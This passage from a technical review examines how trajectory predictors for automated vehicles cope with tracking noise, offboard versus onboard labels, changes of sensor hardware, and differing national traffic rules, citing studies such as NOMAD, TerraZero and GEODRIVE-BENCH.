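Doubling the noise doubles both errors. Halving the frame rate increases them less, because the track still covers a full second. The errors are by far the largest when the track has only three positions, which cover 0.2 seconds. Even with excellent sensors, a tracker can produce a track this short if it loses a car behind a lorry and starts a new track when the car reappears.

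The calculation assumes that errors at different moments are independent, but a tracker's errors often persist. If the error drifts steadily from −0.1 to +0.1 metres over the second, the fitted speed is wrong by 0.2 metres per second and the position after 5 seconds by 1.1 metres. More frames per second would not help, because every new position would contain the same drift.

These figures illustrate how errors grow, but a particular model's errors may differ because learned predictors also use the map and may receive a separate speed estimate.

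### Labels made afterwards and tracks made on the road

Engineers can avoid much of this noise in a dataset by making the tracks after the drive, as Waymo did. The software that produces these offboard labels can use frames from before and after each moment, while the onboard tracks that a predictor receives in use are made without later frames.

*MotionSync* (2026) tracks objects offline, so when a car disappears behind an obstacle, it can fill the gap using positions from before and after the gap, and discard the result if it implies an impossible acceleration. It can also join two broken tracks of the same car. It uses a track's full lifetime to determine whether the object was real, whereas an onboard tracker must do so within a few frames.

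Offboard labels can be about as good as human ones. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) introduced the system that Waymo later used for its motion dataset. That system's vehicle labels scored about one point below the average human labeller's on a standard detection measure. *DetZero* (2023) reports a later system that outperformed the average human labeller, although its labels included fewer distant pedestrians than human labels did.

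The difference affects the length of tracks. Ettinger and colleagues report that tracks average 7.04 seconds in Waymo's dataset, where recordings last 20 seconds, but only 1.8 seconds in the older Lyft dataset, where recordings last 25 seconds. They count Lyft's among the datasets that used onboard output directly. The streets and sensors also differed, so the software explains only part of the gap.

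Offboard labels may also contain information about the future. Suppose a car travelling at 11 metres per second starts to brake at 3 metres per second squared exactly when the prediction begins. Software that fits a line to the car's positions over the half-second before and the half-second after will estimate its speed at that moment as 10.7 metres per second. A predictor could learn that this slight drop means braking, but an onboard tracker could not provide this information because the braking has not happened yet.

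Offboard labels are still suitable for training because they give the predictor an accurate future to learn from. The mismatch arises when the past tracks used as input come from the same labels. A company can instead use onboard tracks as the input and offboard labels as the target. *EgoTraj-Bench* (2025) is a public test of this kind, with noisy past tracks from a first-person camera and human-verified true paths, but it does not separate the effects of different types of noise.

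### Replacing clean tracks with a tracker's output

An early study asked whether tracks were worth having at all if they were noisy. Trabelsi, Beveridge and Blanchard (2021), in *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained three networks on the Lyft dataset to predict 5 seconds ahead from 1 second of history. One received only the positions of all road users at each moment, with nothing to link them over time. The other two also received tracks. The table shows their average displacement error, first with the dataset's own tracks and then with those from a tracker that had won a nuScenes competition:

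| Network | Dataset's tracks | Competition tracker |
|---|---|---|
| No tracks | 1.379 m | 1.379 m |
| Tracks drawn into the input image | 1.328 m | 1.478 m |
| Tracks through a separate network | 1.345 m | 1.485 m |

The tracks improved accuracy slightly when they matched those used in training, and reduced it when they came from the other tracker. Trabelsi and colleagues call the matching tracks noise-free, but if the Lyft tracks were onboard output, as Ettinger and colleagues report, the experiment compared two trackers and is more relevant to a change of software. Accuracy fell most in dense traffic, where there are more chances to confuse neighbouring road users.

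Trabelsi and colleagues also added identity switches at random. Once the chance of a switch exceeded 0.8% per track, the network without tracks did better than the other two. At 1%, switches lasting a single moment raised the third network's average error from 1.345 to 1.485 metres. If only one track in a hundred was affected, the error on that track must have risen by about 14 metres, which is a lot for one wrong position. The random switches may have linked road users who were far apart, which a real tracker would rarely do.

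In *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test on nuScenes. They fed tracks from several lidar and camera systems to LaPred, a predictor trained on the dataset's curated labels. All the tracks came from the same drives, so place and traffic did not change.

Their main score is a version of average precision that also penalises missed and false road users. A prediction counts as correct only if the tracker placed the road user within 2 metres of its true position at the start and one of the predicted paths ends within 4 metres of the truth. The other prediction scores cover only road users that the tracker found:

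| Source of the tracks | Mean position error | Average precision | minADE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated labels | 0 m | 0.757 | 1.21 m | 11.5% |
| Curated positions, linked by a tracker | 0.00 m | 0.730 | 1.35 m | 12.5% |
| VoxelNeXt (lidar) | 0.26 m | 0.317 | 1.67 m | 16.6% |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 0.24 m | 0.285 | 1.60 m | 15.1% |
| MUTR3D (cameras) | 0.55 m | 0.198 | 1.89 m | 15.0% |

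Average precision fell by more than half with the best lidar system and by about three quarters with the best camera system. The miss rate is nevertheless lower for the camera system than for VoxelNeXt, because it excludes road users that the cameras failed to detect. A company that compares two vehicles using only minADE and miss rate could therefore conclude that the vehicle that detects fewer road users predicts better.

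The second row shows the effect of linking separately from that of detection. When a tracker linked perfect positions, it made 165 identity switches, but average precision fell only from 0.757 to 0.730. Xu and colleagues also added errors to clean tracks one type at a time and found that position errors did the most harm and identity switches did less. This differs from the steep losses in the earlier study, perhaps partly because Xu and colleagues switched identities only between vehicles within 5 metres of each other.

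A tracker with better tracking scores does not necessarily lead to better predictions. CenterPoint located vehicles slightly more precisely than VoxelNeXt and missed fewer of them, but LaPred's average precision was lower with CenterPoint.

New perception software may also change the map. When Xu and colleagues replaced the curated map with one computed from the vehicle's cameras, LaPred's average precision fell from 0.760 to 0.302. Further training on such maps raised it to 0.499, only slightly above the 0.460 it reached when trained without a map. Another predictor, AgentFormer, fell from 0.388 on the curated map to 0.034 on a different kind of camera map, then recovered almost fully to 0.361. So moving to a vehicle without a prepared map does not affect all predictors equally.

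### Newer predictors are still sensitive to noise

*Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer predictors by adding artificial noise to Argoverse 2. For road users within sensor range, the position error had a standard deviation of one thousandth of the distance, or 0.05 metres at 50 metres, and speed and heading had similar noise. This sensor noise alone raised the minFDE of DeMo++, one of the leading predictors on that benchmark, from 1.12 to 1.39 metres and its minADE from 0.61 to 0.86 metres.

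A 24% rise in final error is considerable for such small disturbances, although Salehi and colleagues describe the predictors as relatively robust to this noise. The artificial noise also looks mild compared with the position errors of the trackers in the nuScenes test, which averaged 0.24 metres or more. Some of that tracker error probably stays constant along a track, though, and so distorts the speed less.

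They also simulated vehicles that receive the positions of hidden or distant road users by radio from other vehicles. Any error in the sender's own location affects every position it reports. When this error had a standard deviation of 2 metres, the highest level tested, the minFDE of DeMo++ reached 3.40 metres. *Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the experiment, simulated sensors with a longer range, with detection declining between 110 and 200 metres instead of 90 and 140, and gave a minFDE of 3.29 metres. With a radio error of only 0.1 metres, both versions gave 1.48 metres. The effect of a shorter sensor range thus depended on the quality of the radio information that replaced the lost detections, which a vehicle without radio messages would not have.

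### Telling the predictor how reliable each position is

A vehicle's software often roughly estimates how reliable each tracked position is, but most predictors receive only the positions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) give the predictor this information by replacing each past position with a bell-shaped distribution whose width represents the tracker's uncertainty.

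The width has two sources. A detection may be imprecise, and the tracker may be unsure which detection belongs to the track. Suppose there are several candidate detections at positions $\mu_k$, with weights $w_k$ that sum to 1 and standard deviations $\sigma_k$. In one dimension, the variance around their weighted mean $\mu$ is

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k\,(\mu_k - \mu)^2$$

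If two pedestrians stand 2 metres apart, each detection has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and both are equally likely to be the right one, the variance is $0.09 + 1 = 1.09$. The standard deviation is about 1.04 metres, compared with 0.3 for a single candidate. The predictor can learn to rely less on a position this uncertain.

Da Silva Martins and colleagues adapted three pedestrian predictors to this input and trained each in five ways. The first used clean tracks. The second did too, but smoothed the tracker's output before each prediction with a Kalman filter, which combines the tracked positions with a simple motion model. The third trained on the tracker's own output. The fourth added artificial noise that drifts over time like a real tracker's errors, and set its size from errors measured on the training set. The fifth added a teacher network trained on clean tracks and penalised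 the predictor for departing from the teacher's forecasts.

These are the results on real tracker output from Oxford Town Centre, a surveillance video of a shopping street. The scores are minADE with 20 predicted paths:

| Training | VISTA | MART | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tracks | 1.57 m | 0.81 m | 0.91 m |
| Clean tracks, filtered input | 0.69 m | 0.76 m | 0.76 m |
| Tracker output | 0.91 m | 0.68 m | 0.72 m |
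| Drifting noise | 0.64 m | 0.58 m | 0.60 m |
| Drifting noise and teacher | 0.56 m | 0.51 m | 0.54 m |

The predicted uncertainty also became more realistic. VISTA's 95% regions, which should contain the true position 95% of the time, contained it only 26% of the time after training on clean tracks. With drifting noise and a teacher, this rose to 86%, partly because the regions grew from 0.84 to 8.0 square metres. The gain is clearer for MART, which improved from 83% to 97.5% while its regions shrank from 10.8 to 8.8 square metres.

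All five versions received the uncertainty as input, so the differences in the table come from the training method. In a separate comparison, Da Silva Martins and colleagues found that the uncertainty input itself improved all three predictors, though they could not establish how the networks used it.

This video differs greatly from what an automated vehicle would record, because the camera does not move and the road users are pedestrians. The method also does not handle missing positions or identity switches that have already happened. Its uncertainty estimates are crude because they depend on the size of the detected box and the detector's confidence rather than on measured errors. A company would need to replace them with an error model for its own sensors.

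### Which remedy suits which error

The most direct remedy is to train the predictor on tracks from the new vehicle. When Xu and colleagues tried this with three trackers, average precision rose by at most 0.022, but minADE fell by 7% to 25% on road users that the tracker found. Training helped the predictor make better forecasts from poor tracks, but the predictor still could not forecast the motion of vehicles that the detector had missed, and these misses accounted for much of the loss in performance.

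Xu and colleagues also point out that perception software performs better on the recordings it trained on. One mapping network scored 94.7 on its own training data and 62.8 on new data. If a company runs its tracker on those recordings to produce tracks for training the predictor, the tracks will be cleaner than the ones the predictor receives on the road. The company should instead use drives that the perception software has not trained on.

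Adding artificial noise to the training tracks requires fewer recordings from the new vehicle, but the evidence on it conflicts. Salehi and colleagues retrained DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE on noisy tracks. Under the heaviest noise tested, the retrained models had a minFDE of about 1.5 and 1.8 metres respectively, compared with 3.0 and 9.8 metres with a Kalman filter instead of retraining. Xu and colleagues randomly moved 30% of the past positions given to LaPred during training and found almost no benefit on real tracker output.

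Differences between the tests probably explain this. Salehi and colleagues generated the training and test noise by the same method, so the predictors were trained on the kind of error they were tested on, and no road users were missing. Da Silva Martins and colleagues tested on real tracker output and found that the pattern of the training noise affected accuracy. Training with independent noise reduced VISTA's minADE from 1.56 to 0.92 metres, and training with drifting noise reduced it to 0.64. To imitate a new vehicle's errors, engineers can compare its onboard tracks with offboard labels of the same drives.

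Surprisingly, training with drifting noise also worked better than training on the tracker's real output for all three predictors. This may be because engineers can generate new noise each time the network goes through the data, while a recording contains only one set of tracking errors.

Training perception and prediction together lets the predictor use more than finished tracks. Wang and colleagues describe systems that give it the detector's internal features, or scores for how well each detection matches each track. The two joint systems that Xu and colleagues tested did not show an overall advantage. Given UniAD's tracks, LaPred reached an average precision of 0.143, compared with 0.117 for UniAD's own predictor, but UniAD had the lower minADE. Both precision scores are poor, and systems from 2023 are weak evidence about current ones.

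With joint training, a change of camera or lidar directly affects the predictor, so a company with several vehicle models may have to retrain the whole system for each one. A predictor with a fallback for lost tracks, such as *HiMAP* (2026), keeps the modules separate and addresses the different problem of short or broken track histories.

### Waymo's vehicles and the missing test

None of these experiments moved a predictor from one vehicle to another. Xu and colleagues came close by comparing lidar and cameras on the same drives, but they tested each retrained predictor only on output from the tracker it was trained with. Comparisons between public datasets involve different vehicles, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

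Waymo faces this problem in its 2026 fleet, which includes the Jaguar I-Pace, with the company's fifth-generation sensors, and the Ojai, a van built by Zeekr, with the sixth generation. The newer system has 13 cameras, down from 29, and four lidars, down from five, while both systems have six radars. Waymo has also chosen Hyundai's Ioniq 5 for the sixth-generation system, so similar sensors will be mounted on vehicles of different shapes. The number of sensors is a poor guide to the quality of the tracks, since newer sensors may be more precise or reach further.

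A company in this position could drive both vehicles on the same streets at the same times and run four tests, using offboard labels as the true futures:

| Predictor trained on tracks from | Test on the old vehicle | Test on the new vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| The old vehicle | Current performance | Effect of moving without retraining |
| The new vehicle | Whether one predictor could serve both | Performance after retraining |

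The difference between the two results in the right-hand column is the loss on the target. Comparing the top-left result with the bottom-right one shows whether the new vehicle supports better prediction overall. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy varied with distance from the vehicle, so the company should report results by distance and type of road user. It should also report missed road users and false detections separately.

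If the old predictor does badly on the new vehicle, the engineers can look for the cause by correcting one kind of error at a time. They can replace the onboard positions with offboard ones but keep the tracker's links, then restore the missing road users, then remove the delay. They can then decide whether to work on the sensors, the tracker or the predictor based on which correction recovers most of the lost accuracy.

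A serious weakness of using offboard labels from the new vehicle in this test is that they omit anything its sensors never detected. If a parked car hid a child from those sensors the whole time, the test will not count a miss. Driving the two vehicles close together and combining their labels would reveal some of these cases, because each vehicle has different blind spots.

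## Moving to a country with different traffic rules

When a predictor trained in right-hand traffic moves to a country that drives on the left, the lanes in its map run the other way. This is a covariate shift, a change in the inputs, and the predictor may handle it if it has learned to follow lane directions. If the new country forbids turns at a red light that were legal at home, drivers behave differently even though the map, the tracks and the light can look the same. This is a conditional shift, and a predictor that receives the same input will make the same forecast as before.

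### Which differences appear in the inputs

| Difference between countries | Where it appears in the inputs | Usual kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Driving side | Lane directions, if the map includes them | Covariate |
| Lane widths and junction layouts | Map | Covariate |
| More mopeds or three-wheelers | Tracks, if the road user types include them | Covariate |
| Speed limits | Map, if it includes them | Covariate if included, otherwise conditional |
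| Turning on red | Nowhere, even if the light's state is an input | Conditional |
| Priority at junctions without signs | Usually nowhere | Conditional |
| How small a gap people accept | Only indirectly, in how others have just behaved | Conditional |

*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) lists 13 kinds of traffic situation in which countries differ. It includes a situation if national traffic rules differ in whether they allow a manoeuvre, how strictly people follow them, or which road features they involve, such as box junctions and contraflow lanes. A predictor can take a road feature as input if the map format has a category for it. Compliance is harder to include because no map shows how many drivers ignore a rule.

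A predictor's inputs can fail to show which side of the road traffic drives on. In *Physically constrained short-term vehicle trajectory forecasting with naive semantic maps*, Dulian and Murray (2020) trained a predictor on nuScenes, which mixes right-hand traffic from Boston with left-hand traffic from Singapore. The predictor's map was an image of drivable areas, road segments, lanes and walkways, which shows where the lanes are but not which way they run. In two of the published examples, the predicted path ends up on the wrong side of the road. Dulian and Murray attribute this to the mixed training data, since the predictor could not tell the two kinds of traffic apart. Many newer predictors receive each lane as an ordered series of points, so the input includes the lane's direction.

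A predictor trained in several countries can also learn to use one difference between them to predict another. If all its data on left-hand traffic comes from Singapore, it may learn to expect Singaporean driving habits wherever cars drive on the left. That would improve its score in the training countries, but it would also make the predictor expect those habits in Britain or India.

### Turning on red

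According to Ma and colleagues, drivers may turn right on red under most conditions in China and the United States, but generally not in Japan, Singapore or the United Kingdom. To separate this rule from driving side, suppose a predictor moves between two countries that both drive on the right. A car waits first in line at a red light, in a lane for right turns, and there is a gap in the crossing traffic. In the source country, 60% of such cars turn within the next few seconds. In the target country the turn is illegal, and 2% do it anyway. (These numbers are made up.)

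The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the predictor gives the turn probability $p$ and the true rate is $q$, the average loss is

$$L = -\,[\,q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\,]$$

The lowest possible loss comes from setting $p = q$. The table gives the result for this move, for the opposite move, and for a predictor trained on equal amounts of data from both countries with nothing to tell them apart:

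| Training data | Predicted probability of a turn | True rate | Log loss | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn allowed | 60% | 2% | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Turn banned | 2% | 60% | 2.36 | 0.67 |
| Both countries | 31% | 2% | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Both countries | 31% | 60% | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Moving the predictor to the country with the ban gives a loss 0.81 above the lowest possible, and moving it the other way gives a loss 1.68 above. The second error is also more dangerous, because a vehicle that gives a common turn a probability of 2% may drive into the turning car's path, while one that predicts turns that don't happen will slow down unnecessarily.

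Adding data from the target country without marking where it came from teaches the predictor a compromise that is wrong in both countries. An extra input would fix this, such as whether turning on red is legal at the junction. The predictor could then learn a 60% chance of a turn where it is legal and 2% where it is not. An American company may already have some of the data it needs, because signs at some American junctions forbid turning on red. If the map records those signs, the predictor can learn how drivers behave under a ban before it is used abroad, though drivers may obey a local sign more or less strictly than a national rule.

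minADE and miss rate don't use the probabilities, so they stay the same after the move to the country with the ban if the predictor outputs one path that waits and one that turns. Brier-minFDE, which includes a probability penalty, would rise by about 0.34. A company that tests a predictor abroad should therefore include at least one score that uses the probabilities.

### When mirroring the scene works

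If driving side were the only difference, an engineer could correct for it without any new data. One flips the scene left to right, runs the predictor, and flips the predicted paths back:

$$\hat{p}_T(y \mid x) = p_S(My \mid Mx)$$

Here $p_S$ is what the predictor learned in the source country, $\hat{p}_T$ is its forecast for the target country, and $M$ is the flip, which changes the sign of every sideways position, heading and turning rate, and swaps left and right lane boundaries. Flipping also makes a predictor's fixed goals fit the target country's turns. For example, MTR's goals come from the endpoints of recorded paths, which in American data include tight right turns and wide left turns. Left turns are the tight ones in left-hand traffic, so flipping matches them to the goals for tight right turns.

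Mirroring is exact only if people in the target country behave like a mirror image of people in the source country, and traffic rules often break this condition. A mirrored American predictor will wrongly predict that British drivers turn left on red. Mirroring can also get priority rules wrong. At a crossroads without signs, drivers in both Germany and Australia give way to traffic from the right, although Australians drive on the left. A mirrored German predictor would wrongly predict that Australians give way to the left. The unmirrored predictor would get this rule right but the driving side wrong.

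Mirroring camera images also reverses the text on signs, which is a further problem. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) tested mirroring on a model that computes steering from images, using American training data and Australian roads. Of the four methods compared, training on mirrored images alone gave the highest mean squared error (930), while training on mirrored images and then fine-tuning on Australian ones gave the lowest (3.5). At least for steering from images, mirroring was therefore useful before fine-tuning on local data but a very poor substitute for it.

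### NOMAD: adapting to Singapore with only its map

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tested how far a map of the new city can replace recordings of its drivers. Their method, NOMAD, produces a driving policy, which controls vehicles rather than predicting their motion.

The policy first learns to imitate human drivers in 3,200 nuPlan scenes from Boston. The simulator for Singapore is based on the map, the typical traffic density and rough speed limits. A simple program places vehicles in lanes, facing the direction of travel, and gives each one a goal further along. The policy then trains there by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and penalties of 0.75 each for colliding and leaving the road. Another penalty grows as the policy departs from what it learned in Boston, so that it keeps driving like a person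 unless the new roads require something else.

The test used 800 recorded Singapore scenes, each 9 seconds long. A vehicle succeeds if it comes within 2 metres of its goal in that time:

| Policy | Success in Singapore | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 19% | 0.615 |
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42% | 0.680 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
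| Recorded driving, rounded to the moves the policy can make | 88% | 0.806 |

The ranges for NOMAD cover several versions saved during training, and the versions with higher success are less realistic. Local imitation is a weak baseline because 3,200 scenes are few for this kind of learning. A policy trained with both the Singapore recordings and self-play is a stronger baseline, and it did only modestly better than NOMAD.

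The causes of failure show what the self-play corrected. The figures are percentages of all attempts, in both directions of transfer:

| Cause of failure | Boston to Singapore: imitation | Boston to Singapore: NOMAD | Singapore to Boston: imitation | Singapore to Boston: NOMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 33.3 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 1.3 |
| Collided | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Both | 2.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
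| Ran out of time | 20.5 | 6.5 | 33.3 | 9.7 |
| All failures | 57.7 | 7.7 | 63.3 | 13.6 |

In Singapore, most of the imitation policy's failures involved leaving the road. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues describe cases in which it drifted off because the lanes were narrower than in Boston. Collisions were rare, but traffic was also light, with a median of three vehicles per scene. On an empty road, a car can drive on the wrong side without a collision, and it still meets this definition of success if it reaches its goal.

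In one Boston scene with oncoming traffic, the policy from Singapore kept to the left, and two of its vehicles collided head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end, three of the four vehicles had collided, two had left the road and none had reached its goal. In the same scene, NOMAD kept all four vehicles on the right, and all four reached their goals. NOMAD's reward has no term for driving side, but its policy learned the correct side because the other vehicles started in the correct lanes and the goals lay ahead of them.

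Two further experiments suggest that driving side explains only a small part of the loss. In one, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues mirrored the target city and ran the imitation policies again:

| Policy trained in | Tested in | Success, original | Success, mirrored | Success of the local policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Singapore | 42.3% | 44.0% | 55.5% |
| Singapore | Boston | 36.7% | 38.2% | 55.8% |

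Mirroring recovered about 13% of the gap to the local policy in Singapore and 8% in Boston. With 800 scenes, these gains of under two points could be due to chance. Realism fell slightly in both cities. The other experiment tested a policy moved from Boston to Pittsburgh, where cars also drive on the right. NOMAD improved on plain imitation there about as much as it had between continents.

NOMAD's success depends on favourable conditions. All of nuPlan's Singapore scenes come from one district, so the maps used in training cover the same streets as the test. This setup suits a robotaxi company, which maps its service area before it opens, but the result doesn't show that a policy would work on unmapped streets in the same city. The simulator's traffic density and speeds also came from local recordings, although the policy never trained on local drivers' paths. A company could get similar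 figures from traffic sensors and speed limit signs, and moderate errors in the density estimates made almost no difference.

The method also covers only some of the differences between countries. Its reward does not account for traffic lights or priority rules, so a policy could not learn from the training that drivers in Singapore wait at a red light when drivers in Boston would turn. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that local driving culture and social conventions are hard to capture from a map.

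### TerraZero: no loss in Singapore

Wu and colleagues came to a much more optimistic result with TerraZero. Their policies learned entirely by self-play on real or synthetic maps, without imitating anyone. They trained five policies on different sets of maps and tested each in places it had not trained on. The realism scores for Singapore included these:

| Maps used in training | Left-hand traffic in training | Realism score in Singapore |
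|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No | 0.753 |
| nuPlan, American cities only | No | 0.747 |
| nuPlan, all cities | Yes | 0.748 |

Training in Singapore gave no measurable advantage. A policy trained on only five synthetic towns did nearly as well as the others on average across all test locations.

Each score is based on only about 100 scenes, so these results cannot rule out a small loss. None of the realism score's measures checks whether a vehicle is travelling in the correct direction, so wrong-side driving lowers the score only through collisions or unusual distances to the road edge. Wu and colleagues also report a safety score, which is more relevant here because it includes driving direction. In that test, the policy controlled one vehicle while the rest replayed recordings. The five policies' average safety score in Singapore was 0.833, among the highest of any location.

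Wu and colleagues' training prepared the policy for the left-hand driving they call "emergent". The lanes in each map have a direction, and the reward penalises driving against it. A policy that has learned to follow lane direction will keep left on a map whose lanes put traffic on the left.

### Why the two results disagree

One possible explanation is that imitation copies the habit of keeping right, while a reward teaches the policy to follow the lane. The wrong-side collisions in the NOMAD study fit this explanation. However, self-play in the source city is not enough by itself. When Wang, Rahmani and colleagues trained their Boston policy further by self-play on Boston's roads and then tested it in Singapore, it did better than plain imitation but far worse than NOMAD.

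That policy still differed from TerraZero's in several ways:

| | NOMAD study, self-play in Boston only | TerraZero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Imitation of Boston drivers | Random |
| Penalty for departing from human driving | Yes | No |
| Penalty for driving against the lane | No | Yes |
| Vehicle sizes, handling and reward weights | Fixed rewards and handling | Varied at random |
| Other traffic | Copies of the policy | Copies, scripted vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles |

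The penalty for driving against the lane is probably important. In Boston, a policy can avoid collisions either by following lane directions or by always keeping right, and the simpler reward does not distinguish between them. Training that starts from human driving and stays close to it may preserve the habit of keeping right. The variety of cities seems less important, because TerraZero's policy trained only on Las Vegas also transferred well to other cities.

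Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the random variation in vehicle handling and to how they varied and used the rewards. Their transfer study changed only the maps, so it cannot separate these causes. Removing the lane-direction penalty from TerraZero, or adding it to the Boston self-play, would be a direct test. Wu and colleagues also report no success rates for transfer to compare with the 42% for imitation of Boston drivers or the 87–94% for NOMAD, and the two studies' realism scores come from different sets of vehicles and goals.

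### What carries over to motion prediction

A driving policy has to drive well, while a predictor has to forecast what people will actually do. Self-play can teach a policy to keep left in Singapore, because driving on the right causes crashes, but it cannot reveal that 2% of drivers turn illegally on red or that pedestrians wait for longer gaps. A policy rewarded for obeying the law would never turn on red, and a predictor built from that policy would treat the illegal turns as impossible.

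The imitation results apply more directly to predictors, which also learn by fitting recordings. Feng and colleagues' comparison of cities also found large drops in predictors' performance. Unlike the policies in these experiments, predictors receive a second or more of each road user's past track, so they usually start with evidence of which side a car is driving on. This evidence helps less at a junction, where the car has yet to enter its new lane.

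NOMAD and TerraZero are therefore more useful for making a predictor's map inputs robust than for learning local behaviour. A company could use such policies to generate traffic on the new city's map and train the predictor on a mix of this traffic and recordings. The training data would then include narrower lanes and left-hand turns before any test drive. The company would need recordings from the target city to test whether this lowers minADE there.

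### How much behaviour differs between countries

Comparisons of public datasets do not separate people's behaviour from the effects of the roads they were on. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared motorway recordings from Germany, China and the United States. Most German speeds were between 15 and 45 metres per second (54 to 162 km/h), while speeds in their reconstructions of Chinese and American traffic were mostly below 25 metres per second (90 km/h). They interpret such gaps as differences in "driving culture", the informal habits that drivers in a place share. But each country is represented by one dataset, and congestion would lower speeds in any culture.

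*StylePredict* (Chandra, Bera and Manocha, 2020) found more weaving and sudden lane changes in New Delhi and Beijing, and more speeding or unusually slow driving in Pittsburgh and Singapore. It links the weaving to dense traffic and a mix of vehicle types. If so, part of the difference is a covariate shift, because density and vehicle types are among a predictor's inputs. The evidence is weak because the study covers only one city per country and each city's recordings come from a different source.

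The evidence for pedestrians is clearer because it comes from a controlled experiment. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo crossing a virtual two-lane street. Each person wore a headset, walked freely in a room and made 60 crossings. The cars drove at 30 km/h with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between them. Participants in Japan chose larger gaps than those in Germany. This is close to a pure conditional shift, since the street and the available gaps were the same in both countries.

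Zhang and colleagues then trained models in each country and tested them in the other. Neural networks were best at predicting which gap people would take and whether they would use a zebra crossing. Random forests, which average many decision trees, were best at predicting the path across the road, and they transferred well. This fits the distinction between visible and invisible differences, since the shape of a path depends largely on the street, while the choice of gap depends more on local habit. People may take risks in a headset that they would not take on a road, so the direction of the difference between the countries is more reliable than its size.

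### Giving a model the local rules

Another way to supply missing rules is to use a language model trained on text that contains them. Ma and colleagues tested open vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on the traffic rules of six countries. Their benchmark has 5,053 multiple-choice questions on perception, prediction, planning and regional rules. The models had to infer the country from details such as signs and number plates.

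The results below are for the prediction questions, first without help and then with the relevant local rule in the prompt:

| Model | Rule given | China | US | UK | Japan | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 63% | 67% | 54% | 45% | 56% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 70% | 72% | 64% | 80% | 69% | 65% |
| InternVL3-8B | No | 67% | 74% | 64% | 63% | 70% | 80% |
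| InternVL3-8B | Yes | 71% | 81% | 58% | 87% | 80% | 75% |

Giving the models the rule helped greatly in Japan, but it made Qwen slightly worse in India and InternVL worse in both Britain and India. On perception questions, Qwen scored 97% for the United States and 16% for Japan, where it often failed to connect the triangular stop sign with its meaning. With the rule, its score for Japan rose to 82%.

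A wrong rule lowered the scores noticeably, because the models tended to apply it without checking it against the scene. Giving them the full handbook for all six countries was not consistently better than giving them only the rule they needed. A company using such a model should therefore supply the rules for the vehicle's known location rather than have the model infer the country from number plates.

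Ma and colleagues also trained two models to answer as if they had been given the rule when they had not. Overall accuracy rose from 58% to 76% for Qwen and from 61% to 77% for InternVL. The training and test covered the same six countries, so this shows that a model can learn the rules of countries in its training data, but not that it could handle a country outside that data.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the models would forecast actual paths. InternVL answered 49% of all questions correctly with no image, and 65% when given the rule but no image, partly because slowing down or giving way is often the right answer. The models were also small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones have probably learned more of the rules.

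An earlier system, LLaDA, gives a language model the local traffic code and has it correct a vehicle's plan. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues consider this effective for explicit rules but less effective at accounting for how road layout shapes driving, which no traffic code describes. Ma and colleagues add that its tests were small and open loop, and that the system was told which region it was in.

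A traffic code can establish that turning on red is illegal, but not whether 2% or 20% of drivers do it. For a predictor, the code is most useful for deciding which inputs to add, such as whether a turn is legal, and which situations to look for in local recordings.

### What companies do before driving abroad

Waymo's plans for Japan and Germany both started with people driving its vehicles. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues cite an April 2025 Reuters report that the company was about to start collecting data this way in Tokyo. Its plan for Germany, reported in August 2026, began with mapping and specialist drivers. Wayve, which trains its software end to end, says it has driven in 500 cities. According to Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, its general model can drive without local training in cities similar to those it was trained on, but Wayve still needs local driving data where traffic is clearly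 different.

These practices suggest that neither company relies on a map alone when the traffic is very different. They are only weak evidence of how much worse a predictor performs there, because the companies also use the drives to make maps, test sensors and satisfy regulators.

Germany may be a less obvious test than Tokyo because its traffic keeps to the right, as in America. A predictor trained in America may therefore appear to work well on most German streets. Most of the remaining differences, such as who gives way at a junction without signs, do not appear in the predictor's inputs.

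Engineers who know where to look can quickly detect a large difference in rules from local drives. In the turn-on-red example, they would collect cases of cars waiting in that situation and compare the predicted probability of turning with the fraction that turned. If the true rate were 60%, the chance that none of ten independent cars would turn would be $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000, so ten cars that all wait are enough to show that the predictor is wrong. Small differences in custom take much longer to measure. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 independent cases, and more if many come from the same junction. A company can therefore check the written rules in its first days of driving, but it needs far more recordings to learn how local people drive within those rules.

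## Adapting the predictor to its new setting

A company can use recordings from a new setting to retrain the predictor as well as to test it. The options depend mainly on how much target data it has:

| Target data | Main options |
|---|---|
| A large set of recorded tracks | Retrain all or part of the network, or train on source and target data together |
| A small set, perhaps tens or hundreds of tracks | Train small added modules, or update only the last layer |
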